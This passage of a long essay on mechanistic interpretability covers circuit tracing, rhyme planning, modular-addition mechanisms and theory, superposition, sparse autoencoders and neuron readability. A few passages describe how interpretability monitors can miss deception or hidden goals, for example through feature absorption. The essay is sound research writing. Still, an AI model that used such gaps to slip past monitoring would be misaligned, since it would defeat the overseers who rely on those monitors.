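Lindsey and colleagues draw the same conclusion without giving numbers. They hope their methods will lead to safety audits, but warn that failing to find problems should barely change anyone's mind. If researchers reported every prompt they tried and the reason for each failure, readers could at least judge how far a pattern extends.

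### The method in other hands

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the Haiku experiments. Two months after the case studies appeared, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of software for drawing attribution graphs of open models. The company had already used the software to study multi-step reasoning in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public website, includes a graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma.

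In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe several independent versions of the method. These versions reproduced many of the original findings in small models, though the behaviour was often less interesting than Haiku's. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The report calls graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. To find a general algorithm, researchers have to compare many related prompts. Features can make this comparison harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

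Other researchers have applied circuit tracing to new kinds of network. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* describes circuits in a model of protein sequences that recover 82–89% of its performance. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses graphs to isolate what changes when developers turn an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image generators and tests its two main results on other models. Both results held in a close relative of the original model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, only the direction of the effects held, and an intervention meant to correct an object's colour destroyed a third of the objects.

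People still do much of the interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts derived the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group features with less labour. By 2026 Neuronpedia also offered graphs that include attention, which addresses one of the main gaps in the Haiku study.

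### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Researchers have tested the rhyming finding in other models more thoroughly than any other Haiku finding. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that the original evidence rested on a few persuasive examples in one closed model. They added a steering vector for a different rhyme at the end of the first line and measured the effect on thousands of second lines. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used attribution graphs and counted a word as planned only if it also shaped the words before it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched activations from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another.

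| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The plan sits on the line break and shapes the line |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights | Steering changes the rhyme and the words leading up to it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Models often identify a rhyme early but seldom write towards it |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion weights | Only the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 relies on the line break |

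Maar and colleagues call planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in couplets, even though both groups studied Qwen3. Their different tests may explain this. An average over many steered couplets can detect a slight tendency to write towards a rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen looked for circuits in which the planned word clearly influences the words before it. They found such circuits in a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it reaches the noun. Of the five models they traced, only the largest did this reliably, and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

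Ma and Rui's results show why the interventions were necessary. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations, Gemma switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the largest Qwen3 and Llama models almost never did. Those models kept using the last word of the first line instead. Someone who had relied only on the classifier would have concluded that all three plan as Haiku does. The 63% is an average over five pairs of prompts, with individual results from 40% to 90%, but the contrast between the models is very large.

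The behaviour that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku carries over to other models better than the mechanism does. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are both newer than Haiku, so this has been tested on later models, though not on the much more capable ones that companies now sell. The later studies mostly used simpler methods that need less compute than a cross-layer transcoder, but the researchers knew what to look for because of the Haiku case. Lindsey and colleagues had argued for description for this reason, saying that guessing the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it.

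### Patterns without a law

Lindsey and colleagues list several patterns that recur across their graphs. Abstract features usually lie between input features and output features. Long and short paths often lead to the same answer, as with Dallas. Biologists also find this arrangement in gene networks and call it a coherent feedforward loop. Some circuits are active by default until evidence suppresses them, and models often store information on punctuation and line breaks. These patterns resemble the motifs of InceptionV1 and are no easier to predict. Lindsey and colleagues don't count how often they occur. Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs, a project on Neuronpedia, has begun to apply the statistical methods of network biology to attribution graphs.

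The closest thing to a general rule is that larger models use some mechanisms more. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with scale in Qwen3. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs into French and Chinese and found that Haiku used the same features across languages more often than a smaller model did. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the line break matters in Gemma with 27 billion weights and hardly at all in Llama with 70 billion. Nobody has derived either trend from how models are trained, and researchers can't use either one to calculate which mechanism the next model will use.

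## A mechanism described first and derived later: modular addition

Small neural networks can learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. To add $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$, you add them in the usual way and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. In January 2023, researchers published a description of how a trained network does this, and by November others had derived much of the same mechanism from a general principle. The two results can therefore be compared fairly directly.

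### Memorising first, generalising later

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes learn in two stages. A network first memorises its training examples and gets most other examples wrong. After a long stretch of further training with no apparent progress, it abruptly starts to answer new examples correctly. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

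Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered those pairs perfectly, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right.

They then worked out from the weights and activations how the network adds. It places each number on several circles, going round each circle at a different frequency $k$. With $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$, its first weights turn $a$ into $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, and do the same for $b$. The attention heads and neurons combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

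$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

$$\sin(\omega_k(a+b)) = \sin(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) + \cos(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

The last weights give every candidate answer $c$ a score, which is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive constants. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer, where $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$ and the angle is a whole number of turns. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and this network relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

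### Three plus five, modulo seven

A smaller case is easy to work by hand. Let $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, so the answer should be 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give

$$(-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.624$$

for the cosine of the sum and, in the same way, 0.782 for its sine. These are the coordinates of the point one seventh of the way round the circle, which is where the number 1 sits. The scores for all seven candidates, with every $\alpha_k$ set to 1, are:

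| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38, but with all three frequencies it leads every other answer by 3.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Modulo 113, frequency 1 alone would give a lead of about 0.0015, so a network would benefit from using several frequencies.

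The evidence for this account is strong. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the trained network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five key frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%.

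Knowing the mechanism also let them track it during training. They measured the network's performance with only the key frequencies and without them. For about 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular mechanism, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (September 2023) likewise assumes that only two kinds of circuit matter here, one that generalises and one that memorises.

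The sudden jump in accuracy thus had a gradual cause. This interests alignment researchers because they worry about abilities that appear without warning. But the two measurements require knowing the final mechanism in advance, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues had checked their account on networks with other depths, prime numbers and random starting weights, and found it broadly consistent. Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a fairly small change to the network produces a different algorithm. The original algorithm, which they named the clock, has to multiply cosines of $a$ by cosines of $b$, and attention makes this possible. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 with attention fixed so that it weighted both numbers equally.

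These networks average the two points on the circle instead. The midpoint between $a$ and $b$ lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on their sum. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, much as you might ask which slice of a pizza an olive is on. The resulting score at one frequency is

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

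The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, it is 0.62 at frequency 1, 0.22 at frequency 2 and 0.90 at frequency 3. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest, but it shrinks that candidate's lead over the others. If two numbers are almost opposite each other at some frequency, their midpoint is close to the centre and that frequency is nearly useless.

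Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$. When they kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. That circle alone gave the right answer for a third of all pairs, and the first three circles gave it for 91%, so some circles compensated for others on the pairs where those were weak.

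They also varied the strength of attention continuously and found a sharp boundary between clocks and pizzas, which moved with the width of the network. Some networks may combine the two. Many did neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Since attention was weakened in many of these networks, we can't infer from the percentages what ordinary transformers do. But they are a reason not to generalise from one well-understood network, even on a task this simple.

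*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one algorithm. A neuron with frequency 15 modulo 59 responds to numbers spaced about four apart, because $59/15 \approx 3.93$, so it roughly identifies a number's remainder after division by four. Neurons with other frequencies do the same for other divisors, and together the remainders determine the answer. The exact version of this is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which, for example, the remainders after dividing by 5 and by 7 determine any number below 35. The two algorithms are the same at this level of description, but they still make different errors, which are what a user of the network would care about.

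### Representations or cosets

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, in which order matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn any such group through its representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The network finds the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by how closely its matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the clock's formula.

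In one network trained on the 120 rearrangements, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the scores. But networks with different random starting weights used different representations and learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, in which networks share a type of algorithm but the particular circuits they learn are arbitrary.

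*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a rival account. Of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects, six leave the fourth object where it is. These six form a subgroup, since doing one after another still leaves that object in place. The six that move it to the first position form a coset of that subgroup. A neuron that responds to one coset tracks where a single object goes, and a network could combine many such neurons without multiplying any matrices.

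The two accounts are hard to separate by inspecting weights. A function that picks out a coset of this kind is, apart from a constant, a combination of entries from one representation's matrices, so finding that representation in a network is compatible with both accounts. An experiment would have to test what the neurons distinguish and how later weights combine their outputs, which is the step from causal relevance to causal role that Hu and colleagues describe.

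### Why one frequency per neuron

None of these descriptions explains why training favours waves over the many other ways to add. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves from a principle that theorists already used to study how networks generalise. The margin is the amount by which the right answer beats its closest rival, on the pair where that lead is smallest:

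$$\min_{a,b}\left[\text{score}(a+b) - \max_{c \neq a+b} \text{score}(c)\right]$$

An earlier theorem shows that if training penalises large weights very lightly, the network with the lowest loss has the largest margin for weights of a given total size. Morwani and colleagues worked out what that network looks like.

They showed that a neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, in which each term is proportional to the product of three amplitudes, one for each input and one for the output. If a neuron splits a fixed total squared amplitude evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and each product by $2\sqrt{2}$, so the two products add up to about 71% of what a single frequency would give. Every neuron in the network with the largest margin therefore uses a single frequency.

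The proof assumes one hidden layer, training on all pairs, neurons that square their input and an unusual measure of the size of the weights. Squaring supplies the multiplication that the trigonometric identities need, because $(u+v)^2$ contains the product $2uv$. Under the same assumptions, the best network must also use every frequency. Networks trained to match the theorem did so, but the one that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of 56. The theorem doesn't apply to that network, which had attention, ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on its weights. The theorem explains the shape of the waves much better than their number.

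### The order of learning

The margin argument shows which network is best, but not how training reaches it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks train when their weights start close to zero. Most neurons are dormant at first, contributing almost nothing to the output. The weights of each dormant neuron slowly turn towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error, until one neuron grows large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then adjust together, and the loss drops sharply. The process repeats with the remaining dormant neurons and the new error.

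For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent each number as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. The theory predicts that the network will learn the frequencies in that pattern one at a time, strongest first, and how much the loss will drop each time. In their test, modulo 20, the pattern contained three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The loss a frequency accounts for is proportional to the square of its strength, so learning the first should remove 76% of the loss, the second 19% and the third 5%. The training followed the prediction closely. The theory also gives a minimum wait before each drop. Other things being equal, this minimum is eight times as long for a frequency of half the strength.

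The descriptive work had not produced predictions like these. Nanda and colleagues couldn't say in advance when a change would happen, and these predictions come close to doing that. However, Kunin and colleagues trained on all possible pairs, which leaves no new examples to generalise to and therefore no grokking. Their ordering also doesn't apply to the original network, because that network received each number as a list of zeros with a single one, a pattern that contains every frequency with equal strength.

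He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed this case of equal strengths. They proved that the frequencies compete inside each neuron, and that the one that starts with a large amplitude and well-aligned phases wins. The winner therefore depends on the random starting weights, and someone could predict it by measuring them. They also explained that each neuron gives a noisy answer, and that the noise cancels, as in a majority vote, when there are enough neurons with evenly spread phases. In their account of grokking, memorisation is followed by two stages of generalisation, driven by weight decay. This broadly agrees with what Nanda and colleagues had measured three years earlier.

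In the same month, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the theory to any finite group and to sequences of $k$ operations. Their result changes how we should read one of the descriptive findings. If each operation enters the network as a list with a single one, the pull towards a real representation with matrices of size $n$ is proportional to

$$n^{-(k-1)/2}$$

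so networks should learn representations with small matrices first. For two operations, a representation with $n=4$ has half the pull of one with $n=1$, which chance differences in the starting weights can easily hide. For five operations, it has a sixteenth. Chughtai and colleagues had studied only pairs and called the order arbitrary. Marchetti and colleagues argue that the order was there all along and became visible only in longer sequences, where their experiments found it.

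They also calculated how wide a two-layer network must be to solve modular addition exactly, and found that the width grows exponentially with the number of terms. Modulo 113, their formula gives 336 neurons for two terms and 5,376 for five. Recurrent networks take in one term at a time, so they need no extra width for longer sequences, and deep networks can combine the terms in pairs. The theory constructs these efficient solutions but doesn't establish that training finds them.

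In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues give a later proof that covers every finite group under ordinary gradient-based training, again with squaring neurons and all pairs available. They show that each neuron almost certainly settles on a single representation, and on a particularly simple pattern within it. They present this as an example of the learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues propose. The result favours describing neurons in terms of representations, but it doesn't rule out cosets, because a neuron that picks out one of the cosets described above also has this simple pattern.

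### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If the name Edwin Lankester has already appeared and the word "Edwin" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lankester" more likely as the next word. The mechanism usually takes two steps. An attention head in an earlier layer marks each word with the word before it. The induction head then locates a word marked with the current word and copies it.

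Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021 and 2022, first in very small transformers and then, with less direct evidence, in larger ones. From 2023, theorists explained how training can produce them in simplified models. As with modular addition, the theory followed the description by a year or two. But induction heads were found in models trained on ordinary text, so the description was of something language models do, and the theorists had to simplify to explain it.

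Kunin and colleagues count induction heads as a success of mechanistic interpretability, but complain that the field has no theory to predict when such features will emerge. Their own theory covers one related case, a simplified transformer that learns to fit a linear relationship to examples in its prompt. Its attention heads learn the main directions of variation in the data one after another, in an order the theory predicts. But the examples are lists of numbers, and the model's attention lacks the usual non-linear step, so the theory does not yet cover a head that copies names.

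### Whether theorists needed the description

For modular addition, theorists might well have found the waves on their own. The task has an exact symmetry, since shifting an input shifts the answer by the same amount, and mathematicians normally handle such symmetries by breaking functions into waves. In January 2023, the same month Nanda and colleagues published, Andrey Gromov gave explicit formulas for the weights of two-layer networks that add this way. The theorem about margins dates from 2019, and someone who had applied it to modular addition then could have predicted single-frequency neurons before anyone saw one.

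As far as the published record goes, nobody derived the mechanism before it was described. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain "striking observations" by Nanda and colleagues, and the later derivations also cite the waves in the trained networks as the thing to be explained. Theorists learned from the descriptive work that this task was worth analysing and what a correct theory had to produce. They also drew assumptions from observation. For example, Marchetti and colleagues assume that newly active neurons stay aligned with one representation, partly because they see this in experiments. I know of no derivation that predicted the pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues found it.

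Theorists would have been much less likely to arrive at induction heads than at the modular addition mechanism. Text has no exact symmetry to suggest a solution, and a theorist would first have had to decide that copying earlier patterns was an important enough part of language to isolate. Researchers learned that it was by observing what models do.

### Carrying the result to larger models

Some of the mechanism also appears in large models. Kunin and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, that found similar wave-like features in pretrained language models doing arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path finds the last digit by adding modulo 10, and another estimates the sum. Someone who knew how a small network adds modulo 113 would have had reason to look for the first path, but would not have known how Haiku combines the two.

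The derivations apply more narrowly than the description. Over three and a half years, theorists have explained simpler, related networks in great detail, mostly ones with two layers, but no derivation covers the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues described in January 2023.

Size may not be the main obstacle to understanding a network. The original modular addition transformer had more than 200,000 weights, yet its behaviour follows a one-line formula. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with 432 weights that finds the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into that model and still do not fully understand it, by their own strict definition. Both naturalists and theorists could use a symmetry in modular addition that organised almost everything in the network, but most of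 what language models do has no comparable symmetry.

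## A theory that came before the catalogue: superposition

Researchers described the mechanism for modular addition before theorists derived it, but the theory of superposition came first and shaped what researchers later described. Olah and colleagues proposed superposition in 2020 to explain the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. In 2022 Nelson Elhage, Olah and others, most of them at Anthropic, used very small networks to show how and when it could arise. For about three years afterwards, much of the field catalogued the features that the theory predicted and paid less attention to neurons.

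### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and then restore it. Each number stands for a feature of an imaginary input. It is 0 when the feature is absent and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. If $x$ is the list and $W$ a table of weights, the narrow layer holds $Wx$ and the network's output is

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

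Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ measures how far the stored activation points in each of these directions, and a negative bias $b$ together with the ReLU removes faint readings. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, which the experimenters chose. In a real network, a feature would be important if representing it did a lot to lower the loss.

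The experimenters also varied sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

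Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and there is no bias, the outputs are easy to calculate:

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
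| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is present, the network also produces weak outputs for two absent features. A bias of −0.31 would remove these but reduce the real feature's output to 0.69, which the network can correct by making its weights larger. Two features at once can cause a much larger error. When features 1 and 3 are present, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent.

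The pentagon is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. Suppose all five are equally important and each is fully present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others. A network that stores two of them perfectly and always outputs 0 for the rest has an average squared error of about 0.03, while the pentagon has an error of about 0.01, even without a bias. Most things people write about are similarly rare, so a language model could gain by storing far more features than it has dimensions, even if it sometimes confused them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* covers this idea under the heading "Inside Every AI Is A Bigger AI, Trying To Get Out", as part of a popular account of the work that followed.

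This is theory-first work, because it derives what a network should contain from the loss and the statistics of its inputs. But the experimenters supplied the list of features, and the result doesn't show that a language model has such a list. The narrow layer applies no ReLU to what it stores, so it is more like the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained some small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, but most of their results concern storage.

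### Turning the theory into an instrument

If a network's activations are sums of a few features from a large set, researchers might be able to recover the set with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

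Training then minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct the activations perfectly from meaningless features.

The pentagon shows how much the method depends on features being rare. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so someone who sees only the activations can't tell whether 1 and 3 are both fully present or 2 is present at a strength of 0.62. The method favours the second answer because its penalty is $0.62\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. That answer will usually be right if features are rare and independent, as they were in the toy model, but real features often occur together.

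In October 2023 Anthropic reported that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and used SAEs to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into thousands of features that people found far easier to interpret. The researchers didn't know whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024 Anthropic tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model, using three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers strengthened it enough, the model wrote that it was the bridge. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in the sample the researchers checked.

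OpenAI announced an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 a month later, and Google DeepMind then released hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Cammarata and colleagues had spent months on ten curve detectors. No one could study millions of features that way, so researchers used language models to label the features and examined a small number themselves.

### Good scores, missing information

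Researchers mostly judged an SAE by how well it reconstructed activations, how few features it used at once and how easily people or models could label them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that the usual way of reporting reconstruction overstated its quality. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, deleting one layer's activations raises it to 10.0, and replacing them with the SAE's version raises it to 2.4. The SAE has "recovered" 95% of the loss. But the loss of large models falls so slowly with extra compute that a rise of a few tenths can cancel the gain from most of their training compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer typically left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

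In mid-2024, after the SAEs with millions of features had appeared, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-4, basically agreed, and wanted researchers to judge explanations of features as well as reconstruction. Neel Nanda replied that such conversions into compute are hard to get right and that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

Later that year, David Chanin and colleagues tested whether SAEs could identify a token's first letter, which they knew for every token. In one SAE, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" stayed inactive on the word "short" because a feature for that word was active instead, and its direction already included the information about the S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the training objective encourages it. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" by perpendicular directions of length 1.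 Using one feature for each incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent both at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

The SAE therefore reduces the penalty by learning a feature for S that has exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't solve the problem. These exceptions matter for monitoring because a feature labelled "deception" could stay inactive on the kinds of deception common enough to have their own features.

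Other researchers trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had randomised, so the models had learned nothing. These SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automatic labelling as SAEs for trained models, although their features tended to respond to single words and rarely to anything abstract. Text may already consist of sparse, overlapping patterns that random weights largely preserve, or random weights may create such patterns. Some features in trained models clearly come from what the model learned, but a good average score isn't evidence of this, since SAEs can also score well on random models.

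In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an influential negative result on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect even on these. No single SAE feature could match the labels on the training data. A classifier that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of requests. Further training of the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the new requests, so the SAE was losing information useful for the task.

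Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, had just run a broader comparison on 113 datasets. They tested conditions in which SAEs ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over simple methods in any of them.

DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority. In a retrospective later in 2025, the team concluded that it had spent too long improving reconstruction and sparsity without checking whether SAEs were useful for anything. It used that experience as part of its argument for proxy tasks when it announced its shift to a more pragmatic approach.

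### Finding what nobody thought to look for

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues used this point to defend SAEs in 2025, arguing that SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but good tools for discovering unknown ones. Even the DeepMind experiment gave some support for this, because the features its classifiers relied on helped the team notice misleading patterns in its data, which the team then removed.

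The Haiku case studies are better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues wouldn't have trained a probe for a planned rhyme, because they didn't expect to find one. They noticed it because they could read a list of active features from the transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Auditors have also used SAEs to look for hidden goals in models.

A catalogue of features needs to be more reliable for monitoring than for discovery. A researcher who uses a feature as a clue, then tests the hypothesis by intervening on the model, loses only a little time if the feature is mislabelled. But a company that relies on the feature to catch dangerous requests could let through any that it misses. This defence of SAEs as tools for discovery doesn't show that they are the best source of clues. Researchers would have to compare them with lists that take less work to obtain, such as the list of the network's neurons.

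### Cammarata's second look at the neurons

Arora and colleagues made that comparison in January 2026, when they traced circuits directly through a language model's neurons, without having to train a second network. About a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. For questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that carried out individual steps, such as finding a city's state.

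The wider debate began in October, when Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in an open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles, each with one job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. Cammarata says they shouldn't be taken as precise.

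Cammarata cares less about the percentage than about why several things share a neuron. Under superposition, the network combines features because they rarely interfere, so the grouping is arbitrary. Cammarata thinks neurons usually acquire extra meanings by extending to related ones, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up also responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call the combination arbitrary.

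The two explanations lead to different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, a network with less room should pack more unrelated features together. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones were simply coarser. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is the most interesting evidence in the essay because the result could have supported superposition. However, the results are for image models, and the essay is informal.

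Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that had introduced superposition in 2020, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. In the toy model, the output layer reads the stored features back out. But Cammarata says no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads the car back out of those dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing a car there. The researchers published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata doesn't know of one. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share.

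Two studies in November added measurements. In one, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and sorted each neuron's activity by what causes it and what later parts of the network do with it. Using only a language model's written description of a neuron, it was possible to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also passed a harder test. When the researchers switched off a neuron and put in the activity that its description predicted, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

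Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, answered two objections to neurons besides the claim that they mix concepts. Some researchers thought that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Others had objected that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, but found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

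Estimates of how readable neurons are have changed enormously in three years:

| Who and when | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A one-layer language model | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Roughly 90% of poles have one main job |
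| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest |
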